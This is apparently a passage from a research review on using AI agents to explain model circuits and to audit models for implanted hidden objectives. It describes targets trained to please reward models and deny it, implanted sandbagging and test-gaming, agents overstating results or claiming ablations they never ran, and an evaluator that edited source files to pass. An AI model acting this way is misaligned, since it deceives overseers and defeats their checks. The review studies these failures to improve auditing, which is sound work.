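Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way. The circuit adds three numbers, as in "42 + 20 + 15 =". In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found the circuit by removing as much of the model's computation as they could without losing the answer.

They first stopped the tokens from sharing information in the early layers by replacing each token's activations with their average over many sums in which the other numbers varied. The token 42 still carried its own value, but nothing about the 20 or the 15. The model kept working when they did this to the first 15 of its 32 layers, but failed when they extended it to 16. They then found that the last token needs to read from the other tokens only in the layers numbered 15 and 16, after which it can finish the sum alone. The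 stripped-down model correctly answers 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right.

Mamidanna and colleagues described this overall structure but not the role of each component. Khan and colleagues worked out the roles of ten components by intervening on them in 99 sums. One attention head carries the first number to the last token, and removing its output there cuts accuracy from 100% to 19%. Another carries the second number. A main head and two backups carry the third number. Removing the main head reduces accuracy to 75%, removing the first backup as well reduces it to 41%, and removing all three reduces it to 12%. But removing only the first backup reduces accuracy by just two percentage points.

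The team also included four components that look important under the logit lens but aren't. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a component's output to see which tokens that output favors. For one late MLP layer, the correct sum was among the top five tokens in 57% of cases, but removing the layer lowered accuracy by only one point. An agent that relies on the logit lens without testing such a layer will attribute other components' work to it.

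Three people rated each agent's descriptions, and the majority decided. Khan and colleagues left out Qwen because of its poor results on the benchmark.

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini, which had the highest task accuracy on the small transformers, described only one of the ten components correctly. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because the component attended to a suggestive position or pointed to the right number under the logit lens. At least three of its seven errors involved components other than the four decoys. The HyVE scaffold requires an intervention before it accepts a hypothesis, but this did not prevent the mistakes. Either Gemini's wrong hypotheses passed inadequate tests, or they failed and HyVE kept them as tentative explanations.

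The loop worked when Claude investigated the second backup head. Claude first proposed that the head was a main carrier of the third number, but removing the head caused no loss of accuracy. It then hypothesized that the head matters only when the other two are missing. When it removed all three together, accuracy fell further, and Claude identified the head's role correctly.

Recall probably doesn't explain Claude's success. Mamidanna and colleagues' paper appeared after the reported training cutoffs of all three models, and it didn't describe the roles of individual components anyway.

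The difference between Gemini and Claude is too large to dismiss as noise in the ratings, but it comes from one circuit, and a single habit, such as trusting the logit lens too much, could produce several of the errors at once. Claude's lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much. The fall in Gemini's rank is also less dramatic on a like-for-like comparison, because the case study rated descriptions of components, and on those Gemini had only tied with Claude in the benchmark. With half credit for partly correct answers, the description scores are:

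| | Small transformers | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.20 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 scored higher on the real model, although it is much larger than the small transformers. Different graders scored the two columns, so the sizes of the changes are unreliable. But a large model is not necessarily hard to explain when the agent already knows which ten components to examine and the task is as familiar as addition.

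The table is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that each investigator has a single level of capability a. If that were true, a model that did better than another on one target would do at least as well on every other target, apart from noise. Gemini was level with Claude and ahead of GPT-5.4 on circuits without decoys or backup heads, but far behind both on a circuit that had them. Its average would depend mostly on how many circuits of each kind the benchmark included. A team choosing an investigator from the benchmark's task scores would have picked Gemini and received seven wrong explanations out of ten on Llama-3-8B.

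## Agents tested against published circuit analyses

Khan and colleagues could grade most of HyVE's work against source code, but the usual reference for circuits in ordinary language models is a published analysis by human researchers. In March 2026, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested an agent against six such analyses in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, and then examined how reliable the scores were.

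### Reproducing the experts' explanations

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1. For each investigation, it receives 20 example prompts and one component that the experts had placed in the circuit. It can look up token positions, see where an attention head attends, apply the logit lens and patch activations. It starts with attention and logit-lens results for ten prompts, then alternates between hypotheses and experiments until it is ready to write a final description. After the agent has described every component, Claude sorts the components into groups that seem to do the same job, using only the descriptions and the evidence in them.

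| Task | Target model | Components | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object identification | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The best-known task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In the experts' account of GPT-2 Small, early attention heads detect that John appears twice, "S-inhibition" heads use this to make later heads attend less to John, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the final position.

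One of the name movers is head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9). The agent's first results showed the head attending strongly to the person who was not giving, with a weight of 0.87 in one prompt. The agent proposed five hypotheses, including a rule specific to giving and a preference for names in certain positions. It then tried other verbs, reversed the order of the names, added a third person and patched the head. It concluded that the head finds the person who has not yet acted and promotes that name as the next word.

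This is close to the experts' description, but the agent attributes identifying the recipient to head 9.9, while the experts attribute much of it to the S-inhibition heads. An agent that studies one component at a time can easily miss the role of other heads. The agent also wrote that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments tested.

Haklay and colleagues used three scores. For the first, GPT-5 reads the agent's description of each component and picks the expert description that fits best. The score is the share of components it matches correctly. The second applies the same test to the agent's descriptions of its groups. The third measures how much the agent's groups overlap with the experts' groups when each is paired with its best match, regardless of how the groups are described.

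Some of these points are easy to get. In entity tracking, the experts labelled 40 of the 64 heads "value fetchers", so an agent that described every head that way would score 63% on the first measure. In the greater-than task, one of the experts' two groups contains only MLP layers and the other only attention heads, so a description that reveals the type of component may be enough to earn the points.

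### No clear gain from autonomy

The comparison system was a one-shot version of the same model. It received results from the same kinds of tools on ten prompts, with randomly chosen inputs for patching.

The agent and the one-shot version both agreed with the experts fairly well, but not consistently. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component over 4.5 rounds, but did only about as well as the one-shot version, with no consistent gain.

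The one-shot version may already have had good enough evidence. Schwettmann and colleagues saw something similar when ready-made examples removed most of GPT-4's advantage as an experimenter. The scoring could also hide a real gain, because a vague description and a carefully tested one get the same score if GPT-5 matches both to the right expert description. The study used only one underlying model, so we can't tell whether a stronger one would have made better use of its freedom.

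### Expert answers that don't hold up

The agent was not clearly wrong in some of its disagreements with the experts. The published analysis of Pythia-160M calls head 2.6 a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

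They also checked the 40 value fetchers on 500 examples of the entity-tracking task. The prompts list which object is in which box and then ask about one box. A value fetcher should attend to the object in that box and copy it. Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in at least half of the examples. Head 15.5 attended most to the correct object in 90% of examples, but head 24.5 did so in only 17%. Under the logit lens, head 24.5's output most favoured a wrong object in 66% of examples.

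The experts may still be right about the group as a whole. Replacing a head's activation with one from another prompt rarely raised the probability of the correct object (in at most 18% of examples for any head), which suggests that few of the heads make the correct object less likely. But an agent could lose a point for accurately describing head 24.5. A better investigator may therefore be unable to earn a higher score, as with the score ceilings on SAE features, and could even earn a lower one.

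### The same answer from different investigations

The scores also don't reflect how an agent reached its answer. In the IOI task, the agent tested whether a head still worked when both people acted, when one person was mentioned twice, and when a company and a client replaced the people. The one-shot version could not run these tests. If both write "copies the recipient's name", they get the same score, although only the agent has tested where that description fails.

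Haklay and colleagues give examples of this problem but don't measure it. The problem matters most for a circuit that nobody has analysed, because the quality of the investigation is then the main reason to believe the answer.

### Recall and informed guessing

The third problem is that the model may have memorized the answer. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit and gave it no tools or web access. Its answer assigned the published role to 16 of the 18 heads, including all three name movers. It left out the two "negative name movers", which make the correct name less likely, and wrongly listed two heads as detectors of repeated names. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately.

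Claude could recite most of the published analysis when asked, but this would have been easy to overlook. It never mentioned during its investigations that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. In one exception, the one-shot version described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Neither version reproduced the published analysis perfectly.

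A model can also guess a circuit's mechanism. Claude said it didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it suggested that early heads would link objects to boxes and late heads would find the right box and copy its contents. This broadly resembles the published mechanism. Claude guessed that retrieval happens in layers 8 to 11, while the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. That mistake would not lower its score in this evaluation, because the agent is told which heads to explain.

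To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results in the IOI task. Each tool returned

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result,

where α runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (fully shuffled). Scores hardly changed at moderate noise but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, for both the agent and the one-shot version.

The fall shows that the systems used the evidence. The flat stretch is harder to interpret, because a system could do well there either by reading the noisy evidence carefully or by remembering the answer. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the right name. At α = 0.6, about 0.35 stays there and 0.52 moves to a random token. If the shuffling differs between prompts, the false peak moves around while the smaller true one stays on the right name, so a careful reader could still find the pattern.

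The fall at high noise also does not rule out that memory helps the agent when the evidence is clean. The agent is instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may describe meaningless results as it finds them even if it knows the published answer. When clean results fit several hypotheses, it may still favour the one it has read about.

### What recall does to a scaling curve

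Recall is a particular problem for comparisons between models, because stronger models have often read and retained more. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked the details against scholarly databases. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted

recall quality = σ(β₁ log₁₀ P + β₂ log₁₀ S + β₀),

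where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation. Within three of the four model families, a tenfold increase in parameters raised recall quality by 0.22 to 0.24.

A model can remember a citation without remembering what a particular attention head does. But the dependence on S is a bad sign for replication tests, because researchers tend to use as benchmarks the circuits they have written about most.

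*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that larger models memorised a larger share of their training text, but rates varied widely between families, and a more capable model did not necessarily have a higher rate. Researchers therefore need to measure recall for each model they compare.

A simple calculation shows how large the distortion could be. Let r be the share of components whose published role a model can recall or guess, and q its success rate on the rest, which it has to investigate. Its score is

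r + (1 − r)q.

Suppose two models both have q = 0.5, but the weaker one has r = 0.2 and the stronger one has r = 0.6. They would score 0.60 and 0.80, even though the stronger model is no better at investigating.

The clearest control is to test both models on published circuits and on unpublished ones of similar difficulty. If neither model could recall or guess anything about the unpublished circuits, both would score 0.50 on them, showing that the whole gain came from r. A real gain in skill would appear on both sets. Khan and colleagues used semi-synthetic circuits partly to reduce recall, but they note that the problem remains for naturally trained models. Models can also guess about unpublished circuits, so each model should also describe the components without tools, and the same judge should score those answers.

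Another control would test whether an agent relies on memory or evidence. The evaluators could tell the agent that it was studying head 9.9 while its tools secretly returned results from a head with a different job. An agent reciting the published analysis would report a name mover instead of describing the head it had measured. Unlike the noise test, this control would give the agent clear evidence for an answer that differs from the published one.

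### Scoring groups by swapping their members

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads really do the same job, exchanging them should barely change the model's output. The weights of a head divide into a part that determines where it attends (the KQ circuit) and a part that determines what information it passes on (the OV circuit). For each pair of heads, the test swaps the KQ circuits, then separately the OV circuits, and compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

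dist(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The team used 40 examples per task.

A good grouping puts heads close to members of their own group and far from the others. The silhouette score measures this. If a head's average distance to the rest of its group is u, and its average distance to the nearest other group is v, then its score is

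(v − u) / max(u, v),

which ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose heads A and B copy names, while C and D detect repeated names. Let the distance be 0.1 between A and B, 0.2 between C and D, and 0.5 for every other pair. If an agent groups A with B and C with D, then A and B each score (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8, C and D each score 0.6, and the average is 0.7. If it groups A with C and B with D, A's distance to its partner is 0.5 and its average distance to the other group is (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3. A and B then each score −0.4, C and D each score −0.3, and the average is −0.35. The better grouping gets the higher score, even though the calculation uses only the distances between heads and no information about what they do.

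On the real circuits, the average silhouette scores were as follows:

| Task | Random | Experts | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent beat the one-shot version on both IOI circuits and lost on the other three tasks, mostly by less than the variation between runs. So this measure doesn't show a clear benefit from autonomy either.

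A score like the silhouette score could help a user choose among several runs when nobody knows the right answer, but how well this works seems to vary. The rank correlation between the score and agreement with the experts' groups was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 Small, but only 0.03 for the same task in Pythia.

The method's biggest weakness as a test of explanations is that it ignores their content. In the example above, an agent that wrongly said A and B count commas and C and D detect verbs would still score 0.7. The distances can also be misleading. Two heads that hardly affect the output will look interchangeable even if their functions differ, and two heads with the same function may fail the swap because they are in different layers and receive differently encoded information. The current version covers only attention heads, and Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

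It doesn't remove the advantage of memory, either. An agent that recited the experts' groups for IOI in GPT-2 Small would score 0.21, as the experts did, well above the tested agent's average of 0.03.

### Checking the code behind the conclusion

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that checks whether an agent's own experiments support its conclusion. It runs on Claude Code and works through a checklist. It compares the conclusions with the recorded results, reruns the code, tries to reproduce the findings without seeing the original report, and tests whether they hold for new data or another model.

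The team tested it on 30 interpretability research projects. In ten, an agent replicated published work. In another ten, an agent explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Human researchers had carried out the last ten.

In one replication, of the IOI circuit, the agent reported that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the circuit it had found retained −4.2% of the full model's performance. Performance here means how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, so the circuit on its own slightly preferred the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been repeating work from its training data. Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) had already warned in *MechEvalAgent* that hallucinated reasoning was especially likely on this task. A test that only compared the agent's conclusion with the published one could have marked it fully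 correct.

Other problems also showed up only in the code or results. In a replication of the acronym circuit, the agent calculated its main correlation on just the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported 0.66, while the evaluator got 0.72 on the full dataset. In another project, the supposed validation only checked whether a component was on a list. Chenhao Tan describes a similar case from an IOI-style problem and says agents sometimes claim to have run ablations that do not appear in their code.

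Human experts applied the same checklist to all 30 projects. They found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them. It also reported 51 problems that the humans had not reported. Agreement with the humans was above 80%, but fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator could read only the final report or could not run the code.

The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most checks pass. If each failure counts as one check, the evaluator had 71 disagreements (20 missed failures and 51 extra reports), while one that passed everything would have had 87. How well the evaluator performed therefore depends largely on whether the extra problems are real. The human experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that many are, but these experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one reviewer.

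This kind of check makes recall less useful, because a remembered conclusion fails if it conflicts with the agent's own data. It could make comparisons between stronger and weaker models fairer, though Bai and colleagues used only one evaluator and did not compare underlying models. The evaluator also had some of the faults it was meant to catch. It tended to avoid negative verdicts, and in early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, against its instructions.

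## Pooling many investigations in an auditing game

In an auditing game, investigators look for a behaviour implanted in the target model without being told what it is. Because the implanted behaviour is known to those running the game, scoring doesn't depend on disputed expert answers. Anthropic ran such a game first with people and then with an agent. Single runs of the agent usually failed, but a second agent that pooled the reports from ten runs succeeded about three times as often. This is the clearest case so far of a gain from running more investigations.

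### A model trained to please its graders

Marks and colleagues designed the original game and described it in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers commonly train chatbots to earn high scores from a reward model, a second model that imitates how people judge the chatbots' answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 errors through synthetic documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

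The model also exploited errors that the second stage had left out. Nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's belief that reward models favour them, so the team concluded that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. They also trained it never to admit this.

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. After an open-ended period, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Three teams succeeded once they found the few training documents that described the errors. The fourth team failed, and it was the only one without access to the training data.

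The fastest team needed just one researcher working for 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the SAE features that were active until it found one for reward-model errors. Marks and colleagues later found that semantic search, which ranks training documents by how close their meaning is to a query, worked equally well with the same sentence. The SAE did better at the harder task of explaining why the model had added chocolate to an omelette. Searching for text like the recipe returns only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model errors.

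### From 13% to 42%

In July 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had an agent play the same game. It could talk to the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A run took three to eight hours, as Boyer noted for a reading group in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

Anthropic released one run's 781-turn transcript, which identifies the investigator only as Claude. At turn 30, Claude suspected a commercial bias from reward-model training. By turn 132, it had found the synthetic documents, which cite a fictional Oxford study, and attributed the behaviours to them. This was very close to the right answer, but Claude continued for about 650 more turns. It noticed odd behaviours in conversations about beekeeping and sewing, reasoned that no study of reward models would cover such subjects, and concluded that the target must have learned from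 fabricated documents in many fields. A simpler explanation is that the target applied its habits to new subjects.

The final report lists the fictional research as only one of four sources of the problem. It also lists 139 behaviours, some of which aren't behaviours, such as number 129, which says that system prompts can suppress the others. Someone who read only this report could easily miss the important finding.

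The agent identified the root cause in 13% of single runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10 to 13%. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Bricken and colleagues ran many copies in parallel and had a "super-agent" combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. According to Boyer, the super-agent started with ten randomly chosen reports, so it could connect clues from different runs.

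Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning, and Boyer's notes suggest that the agent needed at least one of the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the 2025 agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data, including the synthetic documents, and failed with one trained without those documents. The successful SAE may therefore have helped partly in the same way as semantic search, by finding those documents.

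Bricken and colleagues developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so both success rates may be higher than they would be on a new target. Pooling uses more compute and also adds a stage to the scaffold, so the increase from 13% to 42% reflects both changes. It doesn't show how well the agent would do with a stronger underlying model.

### Why the super-agent fell short of 75%

Let p be the chance that a single run succeeds. If the runs are independent and the reader always recognises a correct report, the earlier formula for k runs, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives ten runs a 75% chance of success with p = 0.13 and 65% with p = 0.10. The observed 42% matches the formula's result for about four runs at p = 0.13, so the other six runs provided little of their potential benefit.

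Shared blind spots explain the shortfall less directly than they seem to. All the runs had the same target, and if they also had the same underlying model and tools, they were like separate tosses of one biased coin. A shared blind spot lowers p, but it doesn't make one run's result depend on another's. Ten random reports would therefore still include a correct one 75% of the time, and the super-agent would have missed the right answer in at least 44% of the cases where one of its reports contained it.

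A shared blind spot can still do harm at this stage by producing several wrong reports that agree. The super-agent receives only 1.3 correct reports on average, and it may reasonably doubt a claim that appears in one report when several others support a competing claim.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses imperfect checkers, which accept a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. If a checker submits one of the reports it accepts, chosen at random, its chance of success is

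[τp / (τp + f(1 − p))] × [1 − (1 − τp − f(1 − p))^k].

The second factor is the chance that it accepts anything at all, and the first is the chance that the accepted report is right. With p = 0.13, two very different checkers would both reach 42% with ten reports:

| Checker | 10 reports | 20 reports | Unlimited reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks most correct reports (τ = 0.41, f = 0) | 42% | 67% | 100% |
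| Accepts one wrong report in five (τ = 1, f = 0.2) | 42% | 43% | 43% |

If the super-agent is like the first checker, Anthropic could improve its results a lot by running more investigations, but if it is like the second, going beyond ten would add little. A test with 20 reports would help show which checker it resembles.

A real super-agent is more flexible than either checker. It might solve the game from ten wrong reports if one describes the chocolate habit and another mentions a strange Oxford study. So even the 75% is not a strict upper limit. But repeating the check may not help much. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool it again, and to fool other judges too.

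### Why a vote would do worse

A simple alternative to the super-agent would be to accept the majority conclusion. When p is 0.13, the chance that at least six of ten reports are correct is less than one in a thousand, and adding more runs makes a correct majority even less likely.

Accepting the most common answer, even without a majority, works better if the wrong answers are all different, because two correct reports out of ten are then enough to win. At least two will be correct 38% of the time. But if 30% of runs settle on the same wrong cause, that cause will usually get more votes than the right one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes how, in general, taking more samples keeps raising the chance that at least one is correct, but the success of a vote depends on whether the model's most common answer is right.

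*ArcticSwarm* (2026) tested voting across runs on 830 difficult research questions. A single agent driven by Qwen 3.5-27B answered about 54% correctly in an average run. Voting over 40 runs raised this only to 63.5%, because the runs that failed on a question tended to converge on the same wrong answer. With the same model and the same number of tokens, a vote over 20 single-agent runs scored 62.5% and a coordinated team of agents scored 82.6%. The way runs share and combine information can evidently matter more than the number of runs.

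These questions have short answers that a program can count. Audit reports are much harder to count, since two reports may describe the same cause in different words, and a single report may mix a correct cause with three wrong ones. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes a similar point about long agent runs and, like Bricken and colleagues, uses another agent to combine the runs.

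### Blind spots that more runs can't fix

Shared blind spots do make the formula inaccurate when researchers average over many targets. Suppose an agent succeeds in 26% of runs on half of its targets and never succeeds on the other half. Its average is again 13%, but ten runs per target would find only 48% of the hidden behaviours, even with perfect recognition, and no number of runs would find more than half.

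Bricken and colleagues also ran the investigator 50 times on each of ten models with simpler quirks. Boyer lists two quirks that it failed to identify: writing code that passes tests without solving the problem, and deliberately doing poor work on research. If p had been even 10% for one of these quirks, 50 runs would have had a 99.5% chance of finding it at least once. A different Anthropic agent, which designs tests for a behaviour described to it in advance, also failed on both. The failures therefore seem to depend on the type of behaviour rather than on luck. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 target models, which allow a broader check of how much p varies.

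Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the original game with a new agent in May 2026 and found that it did better with less data to search. In some runs the agent could search only the target's pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents, while in others it could also search the data from later training. The agent seemed to assume that misalignment comes from later training, so it mostly searched that data when it could. With only the pretraining data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

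Ten more runs with the same assumption would mostly repeat the same search. Assigning each run a different part of the training data would probably help more, at no extra cost and without a stronger model.

Using several different models is another way to vary the runs, but their errors may also be similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

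(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Going from one forecaster to three would cut the variance by only 15% for models (r = 0.77), but by about half for people (r = 0.2). Forecasting differs from auditing, where one model's unusual idea may be enough to solve the case, so these numbers are only a reason not to assume that different models think differently.

### What a stronger underlying model might change

A stronger model could find the root cause more often, or it could judge more accurately which report is right. This table uses the second checker above to show how these improvements would combine. It starts from p = 0.13 and f = 0.2, and the improvements are invented.

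| Change | Single run | Ten runs pooled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 42% |
| Twice as likely to find the cause | 26% | 63% |
| Half as likely to accept a wrong report | 13% | 55% |
| Both | 26% | 77% |

Comparing only single runs would miss any improvement in judging reports. In the third row, the stronger model does no better than the old one on single runs, but pooling its runs succeeds 13 percentage points more often.

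There is little direct evidence on how p changes with the underlying model. The 2026 agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that its results aren't comparable with those from 2025 because the scaffold also changed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that without access to the training data this agent won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Adding the tool that translates activations into text raised this to between 12% and 15%. If a correct answer were always recognized, ten runs would succeed at most 26% of the time without that tool and 72% to 80% of the time with it. A newer model was evidently not enough to win often without either the data or the right tool, and extra runs help much more once a single run has a reasonable chance.

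This game is less useful for comparing the newest models because they may remember the original paper. A model that had read it could name the hidden objective after seeing one sign of it, such as a chocolate omelette. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the paper.

Changing the target can also alter p. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained the same objective into Llama 3.3 70B and released the model publicly. One black-box technique, which prompts the model to continue a third-person description of its own strange behaviour, had revealed information about the reward-model errors in 11.4% of samples from the original target but revealed almost nothing in the new one. The team did not run an auditing game, so nobody yet knows how much harder the new target is for an agent.

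Evidence from other tasks suggests that finding correct answers and selecting them can improve separately. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) kept the selection method fixed and used a larger model to generate answers. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among 16 attempts rose by 2.80 percentage points, but the share where the method selected a correct one rose by only 0.58 points, which is within the noise. In another test, doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share with at least one correct answer from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the share with a correct answer selected stayed at about 38%. If auditing works the same way, upgrading the investigators without improving the selection method could leave many of the additional correct answers unselected.

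But better selection may not require a stronger model. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that reliable selection needs an additional signal, such as a test or a proof check. An auditing agent can create one. If a report attributes the target's behavior to a fictional study, the super-agent can search the training data for that study. It can also invent a new reward-model error, describe it to the target, and see whether the target starts to exploit it. This would distinguish a target that wants to please reward models from one with 52 separate habits, which would have no reason to pick up a new one. Marks and colleagues used a similar test to confirm the objective they had implanted.

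Agents can also review one another's work. Anthropic has tried this in software security, where 45 agents review one another's findings and a separate arbiter decides which vulnerabilities are real. People can also select the findings, but that takes up the time that agents are supposed to save. Another of Anthropic's 2025 agents found seven of ten implanted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations, but left a person to review many suspicious transcripts.

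Stronger models might not reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. If this also holds for investigators, stronger models would fail less often, but a second model would be less likely to catch the remaining failures.

Whether to buy a stronger model or more runs also depends on the price. Ten runs of the 2025 agent take 30 to 80 hours of agent time, plus the super-agent's time, but they can run in parallel and finish within a working day. A stronger model that cost ten times as much per run would have to succeed in about 42% of single runs, more than three times the 2025 rate, to match the pooled result for the same money.

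## Changing the tools while the investigating model stays fixed

Anthropic's auditing game had only one target model, so its results could depend on that model's peculiarities. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools on AuditBench's 56 target models, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigating model throughout. Their results show how much performance can change when only the tools change, but they don't directly show what a stronger investigator would add.

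### Fifty-six targets and one investigator

The targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one target gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy.

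The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the target trains on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of the trained models admitted the behaviour when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues report that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained ones on 9%. The researchers therefore trained every target not to confess, using one of two methods. Both used confessions that a language model had rewritten to remove the admission. Supervised fine-tuning trains the target to imitate the rewritten replies. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also trains it away from the original confessions, and was more effective. Combining 14 behaviours with two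 ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gives 56 targets.

The investigator can always write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations with the target. In most settings it also gets one extra tool. The investigator works until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting what the tools return, and then submits ten guesses. The run succeeds if a judge decides that any of the ten captures the implanted behaviour. This standard is generous, since the nine other guesses can be wrong without penalty, and a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was right.

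### Success with each tool

Three of the tools change how the agent samples from the target. Prefilling forces the target's reply to begin with words the agent chooses. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion makes the target continue raw text with no chat format. Each also has a scaffolded version, in which a second model writes many inputs for the agent.

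The agent could instead read results from Petri, an automated auditing tool. A person writes a short "seed" describing a scenario, an auditor model acts it out with the target, and a judge scores the transcript (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025). The AuditBench agent received summaries of the 50 most suspicious transcripts for each target.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
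| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Each figure averages 896 runs, 16 on each target. The standard error of a difference between two tools is at most about 2.3 points, so the plain sampling tools made no measurable difference.

Five of the tools were white-box. Two steered the target, and the others gave the agent SAE features, logit-lens results or answers from an activation oracle, which is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. On targets trained on documents with supervised fine-tuning, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% with these tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On targets trained on transcripts the same way, it was about 34% with either. On targets trained with KTO, it was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with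 the white-box tools than with chat alone.

Some large effects don't show up in these averages. One target is sceptical of AI regulation only when specific legislation comes up. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained version with supervised fine-tuning. With SAE features, which included some for AI governance, it succeeded in 8 of 16. If the true success rate with chat alone is one in 16, ten such runs have a 48% chance of at least one success, so one run with the SAE was about as likely to succeed as ten without it. The agent did better still with activation oracles (14 successes) and scaffolded text completion (15).

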